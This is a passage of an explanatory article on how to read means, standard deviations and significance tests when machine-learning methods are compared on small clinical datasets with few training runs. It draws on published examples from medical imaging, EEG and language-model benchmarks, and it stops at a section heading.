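# Comparing machine-learning methods on small clinical datasets: what repeated runs, averages and standard deviations can show

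## What a table of means and standard deviations reports

Clinical machine learning fits a computer program to the records of past patients so that it can classify new ones, for example by whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a recording of brain activity fits Alzheimer's disease. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of patients, each with a label that counts as the right answer (often a specialist's diagnosis), plus a scoring rule. Medical collections tend to be small. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, cite a list of sixteen "large" open imaging datasets, the smallest of which covers 267 people.

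Before training, the researchers split the patients into three sets. The program learns from the training set. The researchers use the validation set to guide choices such as when to stop training, and the test set only to measure performance. Varoquaux and Cheplygina warn that if recordings from one person are in both the training and the test set, the program can learn to recognise the person instead of the disease, and the score will be too high.

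The score, or metric, depends on the task. Accuracy is the share of test patients whom the program classifies correctly. AUROC is the probability that the program ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The Dice score measures, from 0 to 1, how much a program's outline of a lesion or an organ in an image overlaps with the reference outline. Authors who propose a new method report its score next to those of baselines, the methods they compare it with.

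In *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision*, Alsaid, Shrestha and Abbas (2026) trained three versions of one network to outline lesions in breast ultrasound images. All settings, including batch size, were the same except for one term in the training objective. The test set had 117 images, 97 with a lesion and 20 without. They trained each version only once, which they list as a limitation.

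This is a limitation because a second training on the same images would have given different scores. A neural network begins with random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and meets the training cases in a shuffled order. A seed, a number the researcher sets, fixes both. A different seed produces a different model, which gets different patients wrong. Mammadov, Le Folgoc and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology*, using the task of finding breast cancer metastases on microscope slides. They trained a common method, ABMIL, with ten seeds. Its AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged 83.7 and ranged from 76.4 to 90.7. In the recent papers they looked at, the best method usually led the runner-up by one or two points, much less than either method varied from run to run.

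A run is one complete training and evaluation. It produces a trained model, which is a single fixed program that a hospital could install. The training method is the whole procedure, including tuning, and it can produce a different trained model for each seed. A mean over runs describes the training method rather than any one trained model. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about one trained model's performance from uncertainty about the performance of a training method.

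In an invented example, a team compares eight methods for detecting a disease from a scan, its own new method and seven baselines. Every method is tested on the same 100 patients. The team trains each method three times, changing only the seed, and counts the patients each trained model classifies correctly.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 86 | 88 | 87 | 87.0 ± 1.0 |
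| Best baseline | 84 | 85 | 86 | 85.0 ± 1.0 |

The other six baselines have lower means. With 100 patients, each patient is one percentage point, so the team's paper would show 87.0 ± 1.0 in bold and omit the three middle columns.

### What the "±" stands for

The standard deviation (SD) measures how far values typically lie from their mean. The new method's three scores lie 1 below, 1 above and exactly on 87. Square those distances, add them up, divide by the number of values less one, and take the root:

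$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+1+0}{2}} = 1.0$$

This is the sample SD, which divides by *n* − 1. Some authors divide by *n* instead, which gives the population SD, here 0.82. The sample SD is 1.22 times as large as the population SD with three runs, but only 1.01 times as large with fifty.

The standard error, unlike the SD, estimates how much the *mean* would vary if someone repeated the study. Habibzadeh (2025) illustrates this with blood sugar in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*. In a sample of 36 people with a mean of 106 mg/dL and an SD of 30, about 95% of individuals should fall between 46 and 166. The standard error is the SD divided by the square root of the number of people, 30/√36 = 5, so another 36 people from the same city would probably have a mean within about 10 mg/dL of the true one.

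An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from two standard errors below the mean to two above it, which here is 96 to 116. The 95% means that if many teams repeated the study and each built its interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

With only a few values, two standard errors either side of the mean are too narrow for a 95% interval, because the SD itself is a rough estimate. Student's *t* distribution gives a larger multiplier, 2.78 for five values and 4.30 for three. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark for language models, reports both the SD and the interval for five repeated runs. One error rate is 68.95 ± 2.44 [65.92, 71.98]. The interval extends 3.03 either side of the mean, which is 2.78 × 2.44/√5.

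Applied to the new method's 86, 88 and 87, these definitions give four different entries:

| Quantity after the "±" | Entry in the table |
|---|---|
| Sample SD | 87.0 ± 1.0 |
| Population SD | 87.0 ± 0.8 |
| Standard error | 87.0 ± 0.6 |
| Half-width of the 95% confidence interval (*t*) | 87.0 ± 2.5 |

All four are correct, but a reader who sees only "±" cannot tell which one is meant. The standard error makes a result look the most precise, but with three values, one standard error either side of the mean is only a 58% confidence interval, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*. According to a conference checklist reproduced in *CLR-voyance* (2026), authors should make clear whether their error bars show the SD or the standard error.

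Clinical papers differ in whether they report standard errors or standard deviations (SDs). *CGBench* (2025), a benchmark in clinical genetics, reports standard errors across its test samples. *Clinical Pathways Matter for Multimodal Deep Learning in Early Alzheimers Disease Detection* (2026) reports the SD over 100 rounds of a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original data, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score on each. It lists an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.45 ± 0.65 for a baseline that relies on a short cognitive test. Numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have an SD much above 0.5, so the entry is either a misprint or some other quantity mislabelled as an SD.

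### Spread across runs, folds and patients

Suppose the caption does say "standard deviation". The reader still needs to know what changed from one score to the next.

In the invented case only the seed changed, so the ± 1.0 is a run SD. It measures the luck of training and nothing else. Yu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Revitalizing Medical Time Series with Vision-Informed Retrieval*, report their results this way. They compare a new method, ViRe, with ten baselines on six datasets of brain and heart recordings, with five seeds each and the same split of the subjects throughout. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of four of the methods on the three datasets of brain recordings (EEG):

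| Method | APAVA (4 test subjects) | TDBrain (8 test subjects) | ADFTD (about 18 test subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRe | 91.43 ± 1.03 | 93.96 ± 0.75 | 57.83 ± 1.82 |
| Medformer | 78.74 ± 0.64 | 89.62 ± 0.81 | 53.27 ± 1.54 |
| Reformer | 78.70 ± 2.00 | 87.92 ± 2.01 | 50.78 ± 1.17 |
| Transformer | 76.30 ± 4.72 | 87.17 ± 1.67 | 50.47 ± 2.14 |

On APAVA, ViRe leads Medformer by almost 13 points, with SDs around 1. But the score is based on one-second stretches of recording, and all of those in the test set come from four people. The five seeds changed the training but not the four people, so the SDs don't measure how the methods would do on four others. Yu and colleagues checked this by redrawing the split ten times. ViRe beat Medformer eight times, with a gain of 6.48 points, roughly half the original margin.

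Readers also can't tell from the word "seed" in a caption what changed between runs. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) splits the subjects differently for each seed on some datasets, but on others, including APAVA, it keeps the split fixed and varies only the training. The SDs in its results therefore measure different things depending on the dataset.

Cross-validation produces a third kind of "±". The researchers divide the dataset into parts, or folds, and each fold serves once as the test set while the others supply the training data. Scores differ between folds because the test patients differ, the training patients differ, and training involves randomness. The folds also share most of their training data, which complicates any statistical test on fold scores. *GCA-ResUNet* (2025), which presents a method for outlining organs and skin lesions, reports the SD across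 four folds for a set of 30 abdominal CT scans and the SD across three seeds for the skin images, which come with an official test set.

The choice of patients affects accuracy more visibly when each fold is a single person, because averages over groups smooth out the differences between patients. *Attention-Enhanced Dual-Branch ConvNeXt-BiLSTM Network for Subject-Independent EEG Seizure Detection* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by only 0.52 percentage points across repeated splits of the subjects. The spread was wider when one patient was held out at a time, with several patients above 99% and two much harder than the rest.

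That last spread is an SD across patients, and adding patients will not shrink it. If a program outlines some tumours well and others badly, the Dice scores vary as much among 10,000 patients as among 100, though the larger sample measures the variation more precisely. André and colleagues explain that a larger sample does reduce the uncertainty of the *mean* Dice score, typically in proportion to one over the square root of the number of patients.

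*NarraSpace* (Li, Sun and Nakamura, 2026) reports both how much accuracy varies between training runs and how uncertain it is because the test set is small. Its method detects dementia from the way people describe a picture. The test set has 48 participants, so each one accounts for 2.08 percentage points of accuracy. Over fifty seeds, the method scored 80.88% ± 2.56. The researchers then kept the trained models fixed and resampled the participants 10,000 times with a bootstrap, which gave a 95% interval of 70.75% to 89.88% for the same mean accuracy. The fifty runs had estimated the average across seeds fairly precisely, but the interval from resampling participants was still 19 points wide. The US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies that submit AI devices, but research papers often omit them.

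### What went into the mean

The number before the "±" also depends on choices that the table doesn't show. The simplest is to average the scores of several runs, as in the invented case. Some researchers average the *predictions* instead. Li and colleagues did both. They calculated the mean of fifty scores, and they also averaged each participant's fifty predicted probabilities to make one decision per participant. Those decisions were right for 39 of the 48 participants, or 81.25%. That 81.25% is the accuracy of a new model, an ensemble of fifty, and anyone who wants that performance has to run all fifty.

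A micro average pools all patients, so large classes get more weight, while a macro average computes the score within each class and then weights the classes equally. *DISCERN* (2026), for example, sorts patients into three diagnoses, and its test set has 56 people with normal cognition, 113 with mild cognitive impairment and 48 with Alzheimer's disease. A program that labels everybody "mild cognitive impairment" gets 113 of 217 right, a micro average of 52%. It finds 100% of one class and 0% of the other two, so its macro average is 33%. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) uses the macro average, under the name balanced accuracy, because its classes are unequal in size. With a macro average, a few patients in a rare class can shift the whole score.

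Many papers also average over datasets. *MedEvo* (2026) trains a language model for medical reasoning in three successive rounds, R1 to R3, and repeats the whole process three times. Each entry below is the mean accuracy over seven benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.57 | 65.57 | 65.57 | 65.57 ± 0.00 |
| R1 | 67.22 | 67.05 | 67.38 | 67.22 ± 0.17 |
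| R2 | 67.42 | 67.21 | 67.60 | 67.41 ± 0.20 |
| R3 | 69.12 | 68.84 | 69.31 | 69.09 ± 0.24 |

This is a good table, mainly because it prints the individual runs. The worst R3 run beats the best R2 run by more than a point. R2 is ahead of R1 by about 0.2 in all three repetitions, although the two look tied in the last column. The means and SDs alone would have hidden this difference. All three repetitions start from the same base model, so the ± 0.00 reflects the absence of random variation in training rather than great precision.

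The SD depends on whether results are averaged across benchmarks first. *MedEvo* averages the seven benchmarks within each seed and then takes the SD of the three averages. The alternative is to pool all 21 results (seven benchmarks, three seeds) and take their SD. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026), which is about image classification, reports both types of summary and cautions that the pooled SD includes differences between datasets. If one benchmark is easy and another hard, the pooled SD will be large even when every seed gives identical results on each benchmark.

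The invented case avoids most of these complications. It has one dataset, one split and a count of the patients each method gets right, and the "±" is a sample SD across three runs. It is also close to what researchers do. *DISCERN*, for example, compares 20 methods, with three seeds, on the same 217 patients. In the invented case, the new method averages 87 patients right out of 100 and the best baseline averages 85. The new method's worst run and the baseline's best run both got 86 right. Do these results show that the new method is better?

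## Deciding what the comparison should show and what to repeat

When the team in the invented example says one method is "better", it could be making any of three claims, and each needs a different experiment.

| Claim | What it asserts | What the experiment has to redraw |
|---|---|---|
| Model claim | One particular trained model beats the baseline's trained model on patients like these | Test patients |
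| Method claim | The new training method tends to produce better models than the baseline's | Seeds, training patients, tuning and test patients |
| Hospital claim | The advantage will carry over to a hospital that supplied no data | Hospitals, each with its own patients |

A hospital choosing a program to install needs a claim about the trained model. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, point out that the trained model's performance matters for clinical use, not the stability of the training method. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, exclude finished models from their framework because only the test data can still vary. The team must choose its model before looking at the test scores. If it picks run 2 because it got 88 patients right,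 it needs new patients to find out how good that model is.

Researchers who would train the method on their own data need a claim about the method. Their patients and random seeds will be different, and their settings probably will be too, so the experiment should vary all three.

The claim that a result will hold at other hospitals is the hardest to support, because another hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients or different diagnostic habits. Testing on a thousand patients from one outside hospital measures performance there precisely, but it is still a sample of one hospital. If the claim is about a training method rather than a single trained model, the team also has to repeat the training with different random seeds and training patients, and redo the tuning each time.

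The invented team changed only the seed. Its results are therefore evidence only about whether the new method scores higher on average over seeds, given this training set, these settings and these 100 patients. That is a narrower claim than any of the three above.

### What makes an average uncertain

Suppose a team trains a method *k* times on one training set and tests every trained model on the same *n* patients. The variance (the square of the standard error) of the mean score is approximately

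$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{patient}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{k} + \sigma^2_{\text{data}}$$

The patient variance in the first term arises because some patients are harder to classify than others. For accuracy, it is the variance across patients in the share of runs that classify each patient correctly. This term shrinks with more test patients but not with more runs on the same patients.

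The run variance is the square of the run SD. It shrinks as the team adds seeds.

The last term comes from the training patients. A different sample of them would have produced different models, but all *k* runs use the same sample. If the team tuned its settings only once, the term also includes chance variation from the tuning. Running more seeds does not reduce this term, because every run shares the same patients and the same tuned settings.

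In the invented case, the new method gets 87% right. If its three trained models mostly agree on which patients they get right, the patient variance is close to 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.113. Dividing by 100 patients and taking the square root gives 3.4 percentage points. The run SD of 1.0, divided by √3, contributes 0.6 points. Variances add, so the combined standard error is √(3.4² + 0.6²), or about 3.4 points, and even a thousand seeds would hardly change it. This leaves out the training-data term, which the team can't estimate because it has only one training set.

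These figures are for one method's mean. The difference between two methods tested on the same patients is usually less uncertain, because many of the patients are easy or hard for both.

Bouthillier and colleagues express the part that more runs cannot remove as a correlation. Runs that share a training set or settings tend to score high or low together. If σ² is the variance of a single score and ρ the average correlation between two runs, then

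$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean of } k \text{ runs}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

As *k* grows, the first part approaches zero and the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average never falls below σ²/2, the variance from averaging two independent runs, however many runs are averaged.

### How large the sources of variation are

In the founding study on this subject for deep learning, Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources of variation on five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in photographs, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They changed each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. The sources were the sample of data, the random alterations that many programs make to training cases (data augmentation), the starting weights, the order of the training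 cases, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. To measure the effect of tuning, they repeated the search for good settings 20 times with each of three search procedures, allowing up to 200 trials per search.

The sample of data caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much. The order of the training cases caused about as much variance as the starting weights, and so did tuning, on average, although researchers rarely repeat tuning. These sources interact, so their separate variances do not add up to the total.

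Redrawing the data changed both the training cases and the test cases, so the largest source of variation combines two terms of the formula above. But on the three classification tasks, the size of the test set alone explained most of the spread. A method with 66% accuracy and 277 test cases should vary by 2.8 percentage points from one random test set to another, and a method with 91% accuracy and 10,000 test cases by 0.3. Bouthillier and colleagues observed roughly this much variation. Small clinical test sets are much closer in size to the one with 277 cases.

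They then examined how to spend a limited computing budget. Their ideal procedure redraws everything, including the tuning, for every run. A hundred such runs took 1,070 hours. A hundred runs that reused the settings from a single search took 21 hours, about one fiftieth of the time. The value of those cheaper runs depended on what else changed between them:

| What changed between the 100 cheaper runs | Number of ideal runs they were worth |
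|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 2 at best |
| Data splits only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except tuning | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

Changing only the starting weights is the most common practice, but it is a poor use of a hundred runs. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible. This spreads the individual scores out more but makes them less correlated, so their mean is closer to the method's true average. A small standard deviation across runs may only show that the team held most of these sources fixed.

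For the final decision, they propose counting how often one method beats the other when both use the same data split and, where possible, the same seeds. They would call method A better if it wins significantly more than half of these pairs and if the results are compatible with a win rate above 75%. A team needs 29 pairs to detect a true win rate of 75% reliably. In their simulations, with 50 runs per method, this rule missed about 30% of the real improvements and had a false positive rate of about 5%. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% and had a false positive rate of about 10%. The 75% threshold is a convention that suited their five tasks, and a clinical team might reasonably want another. In the invented example, the new method wins all three of its pairs, but three is far fewer than 29, and all three share one data split.

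### How often retraining alone produces a "significant" difference

Bosma and colleagues took published, high-performing programs for reading medical scans and retrained them on the same data. Only the random parts of training changed: starting weights, the sampling of training data and data augmentation. Each program was an ensemble of 5 or 20 networks, which should make it steadier than a single network. The last two columns are in points on a scale of 0 to 100:

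| Task and metric | Test scans | Times trained | Run SD | Best run minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer on MRI, AUROC | 300 | 7 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Pancreatic cancer on CT, AUROC | 361 | 7 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Malignant lung nodules on CT, AUROC | 602 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Outlining the prostate on MRI, Dice | 139 | 7 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Outlining the pancreas on CT, Dice | 361 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

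The individual networks inside the ensembles varied more, with run SDs of 1.0 to 2.4 points of AUROC on the three cancer tasks. The pancreas outlines look very stable, but Bosma and colleagues warn that the reference outlines for that test set were poor.

They then compared the retrained ensembles using the paired bootstrap, a common test that resamples the test patients but keeps both models fixed. All the ensembles for a given cancer task came from the same training method, so a test for differences between training methods should give a p-value below 0.05 in only 5% of comparisons. The paired bootstrap did so in 26 of 174, or 15%. Three of the p-values were below 0.001, about 17 times the expected number.

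The 174 comparisons aren't independent, because they come from only 24 ensembles (7, 7 and 10) and one unusually good or bad ensemble affects many of them. Bosma and colleagues also tested each of the 87 distinct pairs in both directions, once with each ensemble as the supposed winner. A pair can't be significant in both directions, so about 30% of the pairs had a "winner", where 10% would be expected. The 95% confidence interval that Bosma and colleagues give for the 15%, from about 10% to 20%, is too narrow because it treats the comparisons as independent.

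As an alternative, they recommend a permutation test on the scores of whole runs. The test pools the scores of both methods, divides them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the gap between the groups is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value fell below 0.05 in 4.7% of 30,000 simulated comparisons between equally good methods, with ten runs each. The test requires a lot of computation, since training just one of the five-network ensembles took about 180 hours on a graphics processor. It also covers only part of the method claim. When all runs share one training set and one test set, a low p-value indicates that the method would probably do better again with new seeds on the same patients, but not whether it would do better on other patients.

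Competitions have the same problem. In PI-CAI, a public challenge in detecting prostate cancer on MRI, the top five scores ran from 0.740 to 0.757. On a very similar task, Bosma and colleagues had measured a run SD of 0.013, almost as large as that range. They simulated every team retraining its program, assuming the same SD for all teams, and the winner came first again only 38% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the simulation treats each team's published score as its true average, and a winning score is more likely to be lucky than unlucky.

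Åkesson and colleagues (2024), in *Random effects during training*, ran a similar check with more seeds. They trained nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining structures in medical images, on brain tumours, the hippocampus and the heart, using 50 seeds for each. On a single held-out test set, the best seed was significantly better than 0% to 76% of the other seeds, depending on the problem. With five-fold cross-validation, the range was 10% to 38%. Åkesson and colleagues deliberately chose the best of 50 seeds, so these percentages are not false positive rates. They show what can happen when a team reports its luckiest run and tests it against an ordinary run of a baseline.

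### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

A trained model that scores higher on the test set may not be any better on other patients. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that in ordinary training most of the variation in scores between runs comes from which examples happen to be in the test set.

Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times on a standard collection of small photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with an SD of 0.15 percentage points across runs and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the SD across runs would be just 0.033 points on the wider population of such images.

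The explanation rests on a regularity called calibration. Among the images that 30–40% of runs label "cat", about 30–40% really are cats. Consider a yes-or-no diagnosis, and patients for whom a share *q* of runs answer yes. If calibration holds, a share *q* of these patients have the disease, so a run is wrong about them with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The variance from run to run for each such patient is *q*(1 − *q*), exactly half of that. If errors on different patients are independent, the variance of the score on *n* patients is

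$$\sigma^2_{\text{run}} \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

These coin flips average out only when there are many patients. In the invented example, the new method has an error rate of 13% on 100 patients, so the formula predicts a run SD of √(0.13/200), about 2.5 percentage points, even if every trained model is equally good in the wider population. The team observed an SD of only 1.0 points. An SD estimated from three runs can easily be that far off, or the models may agree with each other more than calibration implies. Either way, the two-patient gap between run 1 and run 2 is no reason to prefer the second model.

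Jordan found two exceptions, and both are common in medicine. The first is unstable training. When Jordan adapted a large language model, BERT-large, to a small language task 1,000 times, the run SD was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 in the wider population. For a smaller version of the model, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Clinical teams often adapt large pretrained models to small datasets, and three test scores can't show whether the differences between their runs would mostly persist in the wider population or mostly disappear. Jordan separates real differences between trained models from chance by subtracting the variance that independent errors would produce from the observed run variance. This requires each patient's results over many runs.

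The other exception is a test set that differs from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ordinary photographs. Their results varied more on sketches of the same kinds of objects (estimated run SD 0.257 points) than on photographs like those used in training (0.034 points).

This may explain why Bosma and colleagues found so many significant differences. For all three cancers, their test scans came from hospitals that had not supplied the training scans. If two trained models are equally good in the wider population, redrawing the test patients should give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. The 15% suggests that some of the retrained ensembles really differed on patients like those in the test sets. Some of the 26 significant results may therefore well have been correct about those particular models, although wrong about the training methods. Neither study tested this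 explanation, and 24 ensembles are not many. Still, it suggests that a team making the hospital claim about a training method needs several seeds, even if its runs look alike on patients from its own hospital.

### When a run is a repeated question

In studies of general-purpose language models, a run usually involves no training. Researchers ask the same trained model the same question again, and the answer can change because the model selects each word partly at random. These repeats measure how consistent the model's answers are, but they don't test the method claim. A new version of the model has to be tested again.

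Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, showed 153 photographs of burns to three models, five times each, always in a new conversation and with the same instructions. One task was to estimate what percentage of the photograph the burn covered. These are the results, in percentage points:

| Model | Median gap between highest and lowest of five answers | Mean error of one answer | Mean error of the average of five |
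|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 18.76 | 17.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.0 | 12.30 | 10.08 |
| Fable 5 | 5.0 | 7.91 | 7.67 |

Averaging five answers helped only a little, removing 20%, 38% and 7% of the three models' squared error. Most of the remaining error was systematic. All three models overestimated small burns and underestimated large ones, and asking more times would not change that. Fable 5 was the most consistent, but its typical error was still larger than the typical gap between its answers.

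The variance formula also changes. A training run produces one model that classifies every patient, so any luck in the training can affect the whole test set. A language model's luck is new for each answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore divides the answer variance by the number of questions times the number of repetitions:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{nK}$$

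Here *K* is the number of answers per question. In Miller's example, questions range evenly from impossible to certain. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

Miller also warns against treating all the answers as independent. *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool* reports the results of asking 30 radiology questions 30 times each. Accuracy was 34.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31.0% to 37.2%, the interval that 900 independent answers would give. But the model got seven of the questions right all 30 times and four wrong all 30 times, so most of those repetitions added nothing. Treating the 30 questions as the sample gives an interval that extends at least 13 points either side of 34.1%, rather than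 about 3. Güler and colleagues avoided this error by resampling whole photographs and keeping the five answers to each one together.

A steady total doesn't mean steady answers either. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology* practice exam, an older model, GPT-3.5, got between 201 and 208 of 335 questions right on each of five attempts, although it changed between 21% and 33% of its answers from one attempt to the next. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), a model called Luna Decisions scored 89.08% three times, giving the same answer each time to every question it completed. Its run SD is zero, but the test had 1,273 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on questions of this kind still extends about 1.7 points either side.

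## How much three runs can establish

The invented team's runs can at best show which method scores higher on average across random seeds, and three runs per method are usually too few to show even that.

### How uncertain the mean and the SD are

If a method's scores across seeds are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for its mean score, calculated from three runs, extends 4.30/√3 = 2.48 times the runs' standard deviation on either side of their average.

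The run SD is even less certain. Its interval, which comes from the chi-squared distribution, is lopsided because three scores often fall close together by luck.

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean: observed SDs either side | 95% interval for the true run SD: multiples of the observed SD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
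| 20 | 0.47 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

An observed SD of 1.0 from three runs is compatible with a true run SD anywhere between 0.5 and 6.3.

*Nanopath* (2026), an open project for training small models on microscope images of tumours, gives a real case. Its developers trained two recipes with three seeds each and scored every model on the same set of tasks, on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Recipe | Seed 17 | Seed 29 | Seed 43 | Mean | SD |
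|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.6197 | 0.6202 | 0.6160 | 0.6186 | 0.00234 |
| Robust-norm | 0.6453 | 0.6452 | 0.6460 | 0.6455 | 0.00044 |

The SDs differ fivefold, so robust-norm seems to train much more steadily. An F test compares the two variances, whose ratio is 28.5. With only three runs each, two recipes with the same true SD would produce a ratio at least this extreme about 7% of the time (p = 0.07).

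The difference in means is much clearer, and three runs are enough to establish it. Robust-norm leads by 0.027, which is 16 times the pooled SD (the square root of the average of the two variances).

The developers also used these six runs to set a threshold, treating an improvement as reliable if it exceeds 0.004. That is 2.4 times the pooled SD of 0.00168, but the 95% interval for this SD runs from about 0.0010 to 0.0048. When a new recipe is exactly as good as the old one and each gets a single run, the new one scores more than 0.004 higher about 5% of the time if the true SD is 0.00168, and about 28% of the time if it is 0.0048.

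All these intervals assume that scores are normally distributed, and three values are too few to check this. Knopov and Shvai (2026) analysed 1,000 trainings of one small image classifier in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. Most runs scored close together, but a minority did markedly worse, and the worst was 8 percentage points below the median. If one training in twenty goes badly, there is an 86% chance that three runs will include no bad one, and their SD will then look misleadingly small.

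### Testing the two-point gap

The new method leads the best baseline by 2.0 points, and both have a run SD of 1.0. The standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1.0^2}{3} + \frac{1.0^2}{3}} = 0.82, \qquad t = \frac{2.0}{0.82} = 2.45$$

With six scores and two estimated means, the test has four degrees of freedom and gives a two-sided p-value of 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points, so the data are compatible with no advantage and also with one twice as large as observed.

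A p-value of 0.07 also does not show that the methods are equally good. To show that, a team has to choose a margin in advance and find that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within it (for a test at the 5% level). Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The mean AUROCs differed by less than 0.006 and the margin was 0.01, but the interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043. They estimated that two runs per method had about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would require about 12 runs per method.

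Some researchers skip the test and count a gap if it exceeds two SDs. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026) apply this rule of thumb to models of droplet shapes in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, with three seeds per model and the pooled SD. The rule is equivalent to the *t* test with a different cut-off. With three runs per model, the standard error of the difference is √(2/3) = 0.82 pooled SDs, so a gap of two SDs always gives *t* = 2.45 and p = 0.07. For p = 0.05, the gap would have to be 2.27 SDs. The invented team's gap is exactly two SDs, so it just fails the rule.

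Requiring a gap of two SDs becomes a stricter test as runs are added, because the standard error shrinks with more runs but the SD doesn't. A two-SD gap gives p = 0.18 with two runs per method, 0.013 with five and 0.0003 with ten. A team that requires this gap with ten runs will dismiss many real improvements.

When a gap is near the cut-off, whether it counts as significant can depend on the method used to combine the SDs. Hashemi and colleagues compare errors of 0.120 ± 0.001 and 0.136 ± 0.010, list the gap as 1.6 SDs and treat it as not significant. With the usual pooled SD, the gap is 2.3 SDs, which would count as significant under their rule.

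Readers often do something similar by eye, checking whether the "±" bars of two methods overlap. What that check means depends on the kind of bar. For three runs per method and equal SDs:

| What the bars show | Gap at which they stop overlapping | p-value at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.15 SDs | 0.23 |
| SD | 2.00 SDs | 0.07 |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.97 SDs | 0.004 |

The figures also change with the number of runs, and when one method's SD is larger than the other's. The hypothetical team's SD bars, 86 to 88 and 84 to 86, touch at 86.

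### The smallest p-value three runs allow

Researchers who distrust the normal assumption can use tests that rely only on rearranging the scores. With three runs, these tests cannot reach 0.05.

A sign-flip test uses the paired differences between two methods. If the methods are equally good, each difference could equally have had the opposite sign, so the test tries every combination of signs. The p-value is the fraction of combinations that give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. Three pairs have 2³ = 8 combinations. Even when all three differences favour the new method, the observed combination and the one with every sign reversed both count, so the p-value is 2/8 = 0.25.

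The Mann–Whitney test, a rank test, treats the runs as unpaired. Six scores can split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Comparing the two *Nanopath* recipes gives this value even though they are 16 SDs apart.

| Runs per method | Smallest p, sign-flip test on pairs | Smallest p, rank test on separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
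| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

A paired *t* test has no such minimum p-value. *GraphNetz* (2026), a framework for comparing neural networks on graph data, reports it alongside the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which has the same minimum as the sign-flip test, and advises more confidence when the two tests agree. This advice works with the framework's ten seeds, where the Wilcoxon minimum is 0.002. With five seeds the minimum would be 0.0625, so the two tests could never agree that a difference is significant at the 0.05 level.

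Even when a test can reach 0.05, it may still be unlikely to. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, corrects its earlier draft by explaining that the smallest possible p-value is a test's resolution and doesn't measure its power, the chance of detecting a real difference. With six pairs, a sign-flip test gives p below 0.05 only if all six differences point the same way. For an 80% chance of that, the better method would need about a 96% chance of winning each pair.

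### Du's rule for small improvements

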